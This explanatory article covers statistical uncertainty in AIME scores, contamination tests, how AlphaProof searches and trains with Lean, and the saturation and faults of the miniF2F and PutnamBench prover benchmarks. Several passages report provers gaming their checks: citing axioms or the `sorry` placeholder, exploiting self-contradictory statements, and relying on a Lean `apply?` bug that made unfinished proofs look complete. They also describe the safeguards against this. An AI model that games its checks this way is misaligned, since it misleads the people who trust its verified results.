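Suppose a model has a true success rate p on problems of this kind. Its score on n problems then has a standard error, or typical distance from p, of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 0.8, the standard error is √(0.16/15) ≈ 0.103, or about 10 percentage points, on one 15-problem paper and √(0.16/30) ≈ 0.073, or about 7 points, on both papers combined. Roughly 95% of scores fall within two standard errors, so this model could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95% on the 30 problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026*, a ready-made test that other researchers can run, reports a standard error beside each score, which most launch pages omit.

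Testing a model several times on the same exam helps, but only with part of the problem. A score depends on the luck of each attempt and also on which problems happened to be in the exam, and more attempts average out only the luck of the attempts. With k attempts at each problem, the square of the standard error is

(V + W/k)/n,

where V is the variance of the model's success rate from one problem to another, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), with pᵢ being the success rate on problem i.

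For example, a model might always solve two thirds of AIME problems and solve each of the others on 40% of attempts. Its average is then 80%, and V and W are both 0.08. On 30 problems, the standard error is 7.3 points with one attempt per problem, 5.8 with four and 5.2 with an unlimited number.

MathArena calculates its published intervals as if the four attempts at each of 30 problems were 120 independent answers, which would give a standard error of 3.7 points here. That is too small for predicting how the model would do on next year's AIME, and a little too large for estimating how it does on these 30 problems alone, where the correct figure is 2.6. Balunovic and colleagues checked their method by drawing 100 solutions per problem from four models and comparing batches of four. The batches agreed closely, but they all used the same problems, so the check doesn't measure how much scores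 vary with the choice of problems.

Many of the gaps in the table are too small to show which model is better. GPT-5 leads o4-mini by 1.9 points without tools, which is just over half a problem. With Python, o4-mini leads o3 by a third of a problem. OpenAI also reported that, with tools, its smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 98.7% and its larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scored 97.9%. That difference is a quarter of a problem, which is not enough to conclude that the smaller model is better at mathematics.

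Comparing two models problem by problem is more sensitive, since both face the same exam. Balunovic and colleagues used a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' results within each pair of answers and checks how often this produces a gap as large as the real one. On the 2025 AIME, the test found no clear difference between GPT-5 and eight other models, including o4-mini and Grok 4. It did find one between GPT-5 and both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it again counted repeated attempts at a problem as independent evidence. Larger gaps, such as the 25 points between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, are not in doubt.

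A perfect score is uncertain too, although the formula wrongly gives it a standard error of zero. A model with a true success rate of 90% would still solve all 30 problems about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

### Testing for contamination

The cleanest way to rule out contamination is to use an exam that didn't exist when the developer trained the model. Balunovic and colleagues built MathArena to do this. They test models within a few hours to a few days of a contest, using the developer's recommended settings and, on contests like the AIME, no tools or voting. A program compares each answer with the key, a language model checks the program's marking, and a person reviews any disagreement. They also look for suspiciously short responses, because a model scores lower if the service running it cuts it off too early. Their 2025 paper covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions.

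This protects only the results of models released before the contest. The 2025 AIME took place in February, and o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all came out later. MathArena marks such results with a warning. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, two months after the 2026 exam. These models may not have trained on the problems, but the exam dates can't rule out that they did.

Most of the rise appears even among models released before the 2025 exam. GPT-4o scored 11.7%, o1 scored 81.7% at medium effort, and o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 86.7% at high effort. The top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4%. The same three models scored 5.8%, 48.3% and 67.5% on the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder contest that was also new to them. Memorized answers can't explain that improvement. Memorization is harder to rule out for the last few points, from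 87% to 95% and above.

Older exams seem to inflate scores. Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, adjusting for difficulty with the scores that human entrants at the same percentile reached each year. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, often by 10–20%, and by about 40% for the open-weight model QwQ-Preview-32B. The method assumes that a year that is harder for people is equally harder for models, which may be wrong. But the gap was much smaller on HMMT, which points to contamination because HMMT problems are less widely known and so less likely to be in training data.

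A drop on a newer exam can have causes other than memorization, however. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a model that scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% on the 2025 exam, which came after its training data ended. The paper attributes the drop to unfinished reasoning. The model reached a conclusion on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and its answers to all 11 of the new problems it finished were correct. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, since a model that partly remembers a problem may also finish it sooner. The model also gave the right answer to 6.6% of the older problems it didn't finish and to none of the new ones, which the paper considers a likely sign of some memorization.

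A new exam can contain problems that have appeared before. Balunovic and colleagues found the eight near-duplicates in the 2025 AIME by searching for earlier versions with Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research tool. The same search found only one for HMMT. The eight include the problem about number bases, because someone had already asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Most of the eight were easy, and the effect on the strongest models' scores is small. If GPT-5 got all eight right, it still scored about 93% on the other 22.

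Some researchers change the numbers or conditions in a known problem instead. This catches a model that has memorized the answer, but not one that has memorized the method. If the question about bases used 8b + 7 rather than 9b + 7, the same trick would give 8(b + 7) − 49, and a model that had seen the original solution could copy it line by line. Balunovic and colleagues prefer new contests for this reason.

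### Skills that a perfect score leaves untested

Models that score near the maximum on the AIME can still differ on harder contests. GLM 4.5, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, within two points of GPT-5. On CMIMC, a contest run by Carnegie Mellon University, it scored 71.3% and GPT-5 scored 90.0%. Epoch AI rated problems from several contests on a common scale of difficulty and found that public models solved over 95% of problems rated up to 5. GPT-5 solved a little over two thirds of problems rated 6 to 7.

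The MathArena team made a harder test, Apex, from 12 problems in 2025 contests. Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 had each failed each problem four times. By May 2026 the best score on Apex had reached 80%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, so final-answer tests like this don't stay hard for long.

High AIME scores also didn't carry over to proofs at first. The best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on that exam's proofs, although o3-mini had scored 86.7% on the AIME a few weeks earlier.

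Every AIME problem has a solution, so a student or model never has to decide whether one exists. *Beyond Benchmarks* tests that skill separately by taking results from recent mathematics papers, altering them so that they are false, and asking models to prove them. A model passes if it points out the error or admits that it has no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%. Gemini and Claude had averaged 86% and 78%, respectively, on the same project's final-answer contests. This test matters more than the AIME for someone who relies on a model for mathematics they can't check.

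Research problems are even harder. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) sets 398 proof problems based on papers in theoretical computer science. In a single run with ten rounds of criticism and revision, GPT-5.5 solved 11.3% of the problems, as judged by an automated proof checker.

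## Proving statements in a formal language: AlphaProof

A system rewarded for correct final answers, or for high marks from a trained model, can sometimes earn its reward with bad reasoning. Rewarding it only when the proof checker Lean accepts its proof prevents this, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof on this principle, and in July 2024 the system solved three of the six IMO problems.

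The guarantee has two drawbacks. First, people have written little formal mathematics for a system to learn from. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof's network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, but on only about 5 million tokens of Lean proof steps written by people. Second, a person or a program must restate each problem in code before the system can start. Formalizing a whole proof can take far longer. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) notes that mathematicians spent over 20 person-years formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres.

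### What a tactic does

People usually write Lean proofs as a series of tactics, which are small programs that each carry out a step of the argument. This short theorem states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line introduces two propositions, P and Q, and an assumption, h, that both are true. The goal, Q ∧ P, comes after the last single colon, and the tactics come after the word "by". As the proof proceeds, Lean tracks the proof state, which consists of the known facts and the remaining goals.

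| Step | Known fact | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | h: P ∧ Q | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | h: P ∧ Q | Q, and separately P |
| `exact h.2` | h: P ∧ Q | P |
| `exact h.1` | h: P ∧ Q | None |

The first tactic splits the goal in two. The second proves Q with the second half of h, and the third proves P with the first half. If the third tactic also used h.2, Lean would reject it, because h.2 proves Q and the remaining goal is P.

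Other tactics do much more in one step. Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO concerns four numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1.

Hubert and colleagues' supplement includes an AlphaProof solution with only two main tactics. The first uses a library theorem about weighted averages, which gives aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². The second, `nlinarith`, is a general tool for inequalities and finishes the proof using a few hints, such as the expansion of (a − b)³.

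Tactics assemble a complete record of the argument, and a core part of Lean called the kernel checks that record. Tactics sometimes produce incorrect proofs, as Lample and colleagues point out, but the kernel rejects them.

Developers still have to close some loopholes. Lean's keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so AlphaProof's training environment rejects any tactic that uses it. The environment also had a private axiom (a statement Lean accepts without proof) for temporarily closing unfinished goals, and a system that could use it freely could "prove" anything. Hubert and colleagues restricted access to this axiom and separately checked that every finished proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The computer scientist Carles Sierra warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* that Lean would accept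 false theorems if the axioms themselves were inconsistent.

A Lean proof may also fail in a different version of the software. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread that Wieser (2025) started on the Lean community's forum, Timothy Chow reported an error after copying one of the published proofs. Another member suggested that a tactic had since changed, and Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, explained how to find the version the paper had used.

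### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

Earlier systems had combined a language model with a search over proof steps. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, introduced GPT-f, which worked in a simpler formal language called Metamath. It proved 56.22% of a held-out set of theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system, and some of its short proofs were added to the main Metamath library. At Meta, Lample and colleagues developed HyperTree Proof Search, inspired by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Their prover also learned from its own searches, and reached 82.6% on a held-out set of Metamath theorems. Olympiad problems remained much harder. OpenAI described a prover it built after GPT-f as "still very far from best-student performance".

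AlphaProof also adapts AlphaZero. Its 3-billion-parameter neural network reads the current proof state as text, suggests tactics to try next, and estimates how many more the proof will need.

The search builds a tree in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. It repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the original statement, it follows the most promising branches until it reaches a state it hasn't explored.
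2. The network suggests six tactics for that state, and Lean runs them. The search discards any that fail and merges those that lead to the same state.
3. The network estimates how far the new state is from a finished proof, and the search updates its estimates for every step on the path back to the start.

In the first step, the search chooses the tactic a that has the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

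Here s is the current state, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has chosen tactic a in that state, and π(a|s) is the probability the network gives that tactic. The sum adds these counts over all the tactics at s, and c(s) controls how much the search explores. The second term is larger for tactics the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling on one tactic too soon.

The first term favours tactics that seem close to completing a proof. It equals 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the estimated number of steps left, including the tactic itself. With 5 steps left it is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, and with 50 steps left it is 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61.

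The network's probabilities have little effect on this choice because Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which turns probabilities of 50% and 1% into factors of about 0.997 and 0.977. The network therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it suggests and its estimates of the distance left.

Six suggestions may not include the right one, so the search adds more at states it visits often. With the published settings, a state gets six more after about 2,150 visits and another six after about 6,800.

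### Subgoals and the reward

A tactic may split a goal into several subgoals, as `constructor` does in the short example, and the proof is complete only when the system has solved them all. AlphaProof treats each subgoal as a separate problem and concentrates on the one that looks hardest. This makes sense because solving the easy subgoals achieves nothing if the hard one turns out to be impossible.

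Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a proof of 12 tactics in a row scores −12, and a shorter proof scores better. When a goal splits into subgoals, Hubert and colleagues count only the longest branch. Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals that need 5 steps each, and another leaves two that need 1 and 9. Both leave 10 steps in total, but the first scores −5 for those steps and the second −9. This encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. Lample and colleagues had instead multiplied the estimated chances of proving the subgoals, so subgoals with chances of 80% and 50% gave the original goal a chance of 40%.

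AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier state. It can do this because it has no opponent, whereas a chess program has to commit to each move before its opponent replies. The attempt ends when AlphaProof finds a proof or a disproof, or when it uses up its allotted computation.

### Turning a million problems into 80 million

The network first learned to predict code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, a large library of Lean proofs written by people. These steps taught it Lean's syntax and how to make initial estimates of proof length, but they were far too few to bring it to olympiad level.

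For the next stage, reinforcement learning, AlphaProof needed problems but not solutions, because it could find proofs by itself and Lean could check them. Google DeepMind turned about a million problems in ordinary language into Lean statements using autoformalization, the automatic translation of mathematical text into a formal language.

The translator was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and explained their reasoning for about 50 of them. The model then practised on problems that experts had already translated. Two correct translations can look different in code, so AlphaProof tried to prove that the model's version was equivalent to the expert's. When it succeeded, the model's translation became new training data, and the collection grew to about 70,000 examples.

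Before the 2024 IMO, Lean experts judged the system's translations of 50 olympiad problems and found 60% correct. The figure was 81.3% for algebra but only 33.3% for combinatorics. The training set included several translations of each problem, which made it more likely that at least one was right and brought the total number of translations to about 80 million.

A wrong translation is still useful for training. Suppose the original problem asks for a proof that 2ⁿ > n² for every whole number n greater than 4, and the translation leaves out the condition on n. The new statement is false, because 2³ = 8 and 3² = 9. AlphaProof can disprove it with this counterexample, and Lean can check the disproof. The reward is correct for the statement in the code, even though it differs from the original problem. Such errors don't teach the system false mathematics, but they waste some computation, and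 too many could fill the training set with problems unlike those in real contests.

### Learning from proofs and disproofs

During the main training, a program called the matchmaker selected a statement and told AlphaProof, at random, either to prove it or to disprove it. Hubert and colleagues put the chance of a disproof task at 50% in their supplement. The search budget started at 250 simulations, where one simulation is one pass through the three steps above. It rose by 17% for each recent failure on the same problem, up to a maximum of 16,000.

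The matchmaker gave priority to new problems and to those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It rarely returned to a problem after 12 successes in a row, and it dropped statements that AlphaProof had disproved. GRPO likewise learns only from problems that a model solves on some attempts and fails on others, but the matchmaker also gave more search to problems that AlphaProof kept failing.

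When a search succeeded, the network trained on the steps of the finished proof or disproof, learning to suggest the tactics that had worked and to estimate more accurately how many steps were left. It did not train on failed attempts. A long search could find a proof that the network would have been unlikely to write without searching, and training on that proof made similar ones easier to find later.

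Hubert and colleagues found that the fully trained system solved about 30% of the past IMO problems they tested with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions with less training could not reach that level even with vastly more search, so the improvement came from better suggestions and estimates.

The table gives the cost in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is a day's work by one of Google's specialized AI chips.

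| Stage | Training material | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | Not stated |
| Imitating human proofs | About 300,000 steps from Mathlib | About 10 TPU-days |
| Autoformalization | About 1 million problems | About 100,000 TPU-days |
| Main reinforcement learning | About 80 million formal statements | About 80,000 TPU-days |

Google DeepMind could run the main training in 20 days on 4,000 chips. The last two stages would take almost 500 years on a single chip. Translating the problems took more computation than training the system to solve them.

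### Training on one problem at a time

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it trains further on variants of that problem.

Gemini writes many of the variants, guided by 791 examples. It may simplify or generalize the problem, propose an intermediate result, or look for an analogy. Other programs make systematic changes to the assumptions or the goal. The most promising variants become starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of valid Lean statements for a single problem.

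For example, a variant of the 2020 inequality might keep only two of the four numbers, with a ≥ b > 0 and a + b = 1. The same theorem about weighted averages reduces this version to (a + 2b)(a² + b²) < 1. Replacing a with 1 − b turns the left side into 1 − b + 2b³, which is less than 1 because b is at most 1/2. A system that finds this proof has practised the main idea it needs for the full problem.

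AlphaProof then repeats its main training method on the variants and the original problem, and stops when it proves the original. It can learn from its proofs of the easier variants even while it keeps failing on the original. Lean still checks every proof, so AlphaProof doesn't need human solutions or reference answers for this training.

Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past IMO problems, which experts had translated by hand. The set excludes geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the necessary concepts.

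| Method | Computation per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the second and solves about 38 more problems. Contamination could account for some successes, because the general pretraining may have included ordinary-language solutions to old IMO problems. Hubert and colleagues removed all Lean code from that stage, so it did not include formal proofs of them, and they later filtered out similar problems. The 2024 IMO was a cleaner test because its problems were new.

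### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind stopped the main training and froze the system's settings before the IMO released its problems. It had also arranged for two mathematicians to mark any solutions under the IMO's rules. They were Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee.

Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Problem 5, in combinatorics, was so awkward to translate that they had not finished it by the end of the first day. Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem.

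Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for instance, asks for all real numbers α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python, proposed 500 candidate answers for each such problem. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. The candidate "all whole numbers", for example, fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. The correct answer is the even integers.

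With this method, AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. The paper's general description, that AlphaProof rapidly refuted the vast majority of wrong candidates, doesn't fit Problem 6, the hardest problem it solved.

Wieser (2024) confirmed in an earlier forum thread, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, that the statement AlphaProof received had a blank in place of the answer. The published Lean theorems do contain the answers, which could give the impression that people supplied them.

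AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning on each. Only five human contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Gowers and Myers gave full marks to all four solutions, for a total of 28 out of 42. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) places this score at the top of the silver range, one point below gold. Gemini's guesses had also included the right answer to Problem 5, but the system earned no points for it without a proof.

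In February 2026, a forum member pointed out that the paper gives AlphaProof's complete proof of Problem 2 in one figure but marks the problem as unsolved in another. The second figure may describe a different version or run of the system, but nobody in the discussion had confirmed this.

### Time, translation and computation

The most common objection was that AlphaProof took far longer than the students. According to Scientific American, some problems took it more than 60 hours, while students had nine hours for the whole exam. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked on the forum whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem, and said the students would also have solved more with that much time. Gowers agreed that the students would have scored higher, but considered the result well beyond what automatic provers could do before.

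Hubert and colleagues argue similarly, accepting that AlphaProof took far longer than the contest allows but replying that earlier systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest IMO problems. This comparison supports their claim of a large advance in automated proof, but it doesn't make the score equivalent to a student's silver medal, which also reflects the ability to solve problems quickly.

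The second objection is that people translated the problems into Lean. Hubert and colleagues had consulted the judges, who were mainly concerned with whether the system could solve the formal statements. They also compared the translations to the ones contestants receive in their own languages. The comparison is weak, because a Lean translator must decide how to represent every object and rule in the problem, and for Problem 5 that took experts more than a day. Myers noted on the forum that people could easily make a mistake in a formal statement of that problem unless they also formalized a solution.

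In a side experiment, the autoformalization system correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. Human translation was therefore probably not essential to those 21 points. However, AlphaProof worked from the experts' versions, and the experiment did not test the whole process without them.

The hardest objection to answer is the amount of computation AlphaProof requires. Ramón López de Mántaras, an AI researcher, told Science Media Centre Spain that such high requirements raise concerns about whether other scientists can reproduce the work. Hubert and colleagues concede that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups. They describe AlphaProof as pathfinding research whose computing requirements later work can reduce, and they promised an interactive tool so that others could explore the system. The tool would let outsiders test AlphaProof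 on new problems, but checking how much each part of the training contributed would still take far more computing power than most universities have.

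## Comparing formal provers on miniF2F and PutnamBench

Lean applies the same rules to every proof, so developers can compare provers by running them on the same formal statements. Most have used miniF2F, which contains mainly school and olympiad problems, and PutnamBench, which comes from the undergraduate Putnam Competition. The best score on miniF2F rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% in 2025, and the best on PutnamBench rose from a handful of problems in 2024 to all 672 in 2026.

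### What the benchmarks contain

*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) presented 488 hand-translated statements, split evenly between a validation set for tuning a system and a test set. Each half has only 20 IMO problems, with 60 from the AMC and AIME, 130 from the MATH benchmark and 34 from course material and similar sources. Most of the problems are therefore well below olympiad difficulty. They lean towards algebra, number theory and inequalities because formal libraries had little geometry or combinatorics at the time.

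OpenAI's GPT-f solved 24.6% of the test half with one search per problem and 29.2% with eight. Lean's own automation accounts for part of this result, since a program with no neural network solved 18.0% by trying a fixed list of tactics. GPT-f added the hints that these tactics need. In one problem, a² + b² = 2 and the goal is to prove ab ≤ 1. The tactic `nlinarith` fails on its own but succeeds when GPT-f supplies the fact that (a − b)² is never negative.

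*PutnamBench* (2024) began with 640 problems, and the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* website now lists 672 in Lean. According to the website, about 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The benchmark stores the answer separately, so a developer can either give it to the prover or make the prover find it. The leaderboard has a track for each option, as the references in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) show.

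At first, the Texas team's methods together solved less than 1% of PutnamBench's problems. GPT-4o proved one in Lean in ten attempts. The website's sample proof by GPT-4o is for an unusually easy problem from 1988, which is to show that for any whole numbers a and b of at least 2, ab can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. GPT-4o chose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and Lean's tactics did the algebra.

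### The rise to saturation

The first table covers the test half of miniF2F. The 2021 scores are from Zheng and colleagues, and most of the others are from Hubert and colleagues, who listed each rival's strongest published result but not its computing budget. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) gives the score for Seed-Prover, which the Chinese company ByteDance built.

| Date | Prover | Score | Budget per problem |
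|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Fixed list of tactics | 18.0% | One search |
| September 2021 | GPT-f | 29.2% | Eight searches |
| 2022 | GPT-f, trained further on its own proofs | 36.6% | Not listed |
| 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | Not listed |
| 2024 | InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 43.4% | Not listed |
| April 2025 | Kimina-Prover Preview | 80.7% | Not listed |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | Not listed |
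| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | Not listed |
| November 2025 | AlphaProof | 96.3% | 2 TPU-minutes |
| November 2025 | AlphaProof | 99.6% | 500 TPU-days |

AlphaProof's last 3.3 points, or about eight problems, took 360,000 times as much computation per problem. A score of 99.6% leaves one problem unsolved.

Most of the PutnamBench figures come from a copy of the leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). The final row comes from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), which describes a system that coordinates general-purpose language models.

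| Date | Prover | Solved, of 672 | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 (of 640) | 10 attempts |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 329 | "Medium" setting |
| By December 2025 | Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an H20 chip |
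| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 | $400 limit, $54 on average |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 | $1,400 limit, $68 on average |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 | $74 on average, $1,469 at most |

Aleph's complete set of proofs cost just under $50,000, and the slowest proof took more than 69 hours. According to Manrique and colleagues, four systems had reported solving all 672 problems by October 2026, so PutnamBench no longer distinguishes the top systems either.

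### From single tactics to planned proofs

GPT-f, HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof all build a proof one tactic at a time. Other provers write a whole proof and then submit it to Lean. At first these proofs were short. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) report in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that the first Goedel-Prover's longest proof for miniF2F had about ten lines. Kimina-Prover wrote proofs of up to a few hundred lines. Both Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 mixed explanations in ordinary language with the Lean code, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also learned to split a theorem into subgoals. Goedel-Prover-V2 added self-correction.

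Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, combines planning in prose with a step-by-step search. Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* (2025) describes this process:

1. A language model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. It reorganizes the proof into lemmas, which are intermediate results, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and uses Lean's error messages to correct them.
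4. A search program tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem, using the lemmas it has proved.
5. If the theorem is still unproved, the model sees which lemmas succeeded, keeps those and proposes others.

Like AlphaProof, Aristotle can train on its own attempts at a hard problem. Its informal plan doesn't have to be correct, because Lean will reject any step that fails. For example, its plan for Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO treated a sequence that falls at one point as one that keeps falling. Aristotle kept the main idea and repaired the error while writing the formal proof.

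Seed-Prover also splits problems into lemmas and reuses the ones it has proved, but it writes a whole proof at once and revises it until Lean accepts it. Harmonic considers this the most fundamental difference between the two systems. Both reached similar olympiad results in the same month, which suggests that planning, lemmas and feedback from Lean matter more than whether a prover works step by step. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only two systems, which also differed in their models and training.

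Aristotle proved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO, which would earn 35 points, enough for gold. Harmonic's staff translated all the problem statements into Lean by hand, while Aristotle translated its own lemmas. When a problem asked for an answer, a language model with programming tools proposed candidates. A separate program handled geometry. Harmonic used a model with over 200 billion parameters, ran many copies in parallel and repeated the revision cycle several times. It doesn't state the total computation used.

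Harmonic also credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, but ByteDance lists Problem 2, the geometry problem, as solved by a program called Seed-Geometry. In a Lean forum thread (Davis and Myers, 2025), Joseph Myers took this to mean that the solution was not in Lean, and so not directly comparable with proofs that were. Harmonic doesn't say in its account who translated Seed-Prover's problem statements.

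### The 2025 Putnam exam

The Putnam exam of December 6, 2025 gave provers 12 new problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved 8 by the end of the contest and the other 4 over the following days. Its proof of the first problem took 110 minutes and ran to 652 lines of Lean, and its proof of the third took 165 minutes and ran to 1,333 lines. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 problems in nine hours, according to a forum thread. Seed-Prover could use Python, but Kelly Davis complained in the thread that ByteDance had said little about how it did so.

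Eight complete solutions would earn 80 points. Students had six hours, and their median score was 2 and their top score 110. As with AlphaProof's 2024 result, solutions that took longer than students were allowed don't belong in a comparison with their scores.

### Checked proofs of the wrong statement

Lean doesn't check that a formal statement matches the contest problem, and in these benchmarks many don't.

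One miniF2F problem, which Ospanov and colleagues examined, gives a real number r with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is true with the cube root that students learn. The Lean version instead raised r to the power 1/3, and Mathlib defines such powers of negative numbers in a way that fits its treatment of complex numbers. If r is negative, the result is half the cube root of −r. The number r = −(3 + √5)³ therefore meets the condition, because

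(3 + √5)/2 + 2/(3 + √5) = 3.

But r³ + 1/r³ is then negative and can't equal 5778, so no prover could solve the problem as written. Kimina-Prover solved it after Ospanov and colleagues corrected the definition.

Other errors make a statement trivial to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem from another benchmark, CombiBench, about the shortest period of a repeating sequence. The translation included the assumption that no number smaller than N was a period, but did not exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so the assumption contradicts itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could earn credit without doing any of the intended mathematics.

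Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. Many were false alarms or repeats, but the checks could prove that 398 were real faults. Half of these arose because one benchmark, ProverBench, contained 199 axioms that a prover could cite instead of finding a proof.

Faults in a benchmark can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 unprovable statements, on which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover scored zero. After the statements were corrected, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. PutnamBench had similar errors. Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph found counterexamples to 15 statements while reaching its score of 668. By August 2026 the company had corrected 28 statements, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the corrections. The perfect score is therefore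 for a corrected benchmark, and some of the problems that earlier provers failed were impossible when they tried them.

Sometimes the checking software is at fault. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug in a tactic called `apply?` could make an unfinished proof look complete. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Lean's kernel had not verified these proofs, so the bug doesn't undermine the kernel. A newer tool, Comparator, checks that a submission proves exactly the given statement and uses only permitted axioms.

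### Versions, answers and budgets

Several versions of miniF2F are in use, and papers often don't specify which one they used. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of its statements and found 16 that were unprovable, 13 of them in the test half. The highest possible score on the version they started from was therefore 231 out of 244, or 94.7%. Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof's scores come from a corrected version. Seed-Prover's 99.6% must as well, because it is above that maximum.

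Many of the original statements also included the answer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that proving a known answer can be much easier than finding one. Ospanov and colleagues released one corrected version that still gives the answers and another that restores the AMC and IMO problems to their contest form, where the prover must find the answer or pick it from the choices. They gave each of five provers 32 attempts at every test problem.

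| Prover | Original | Corrected, answers given | Corrected, contest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

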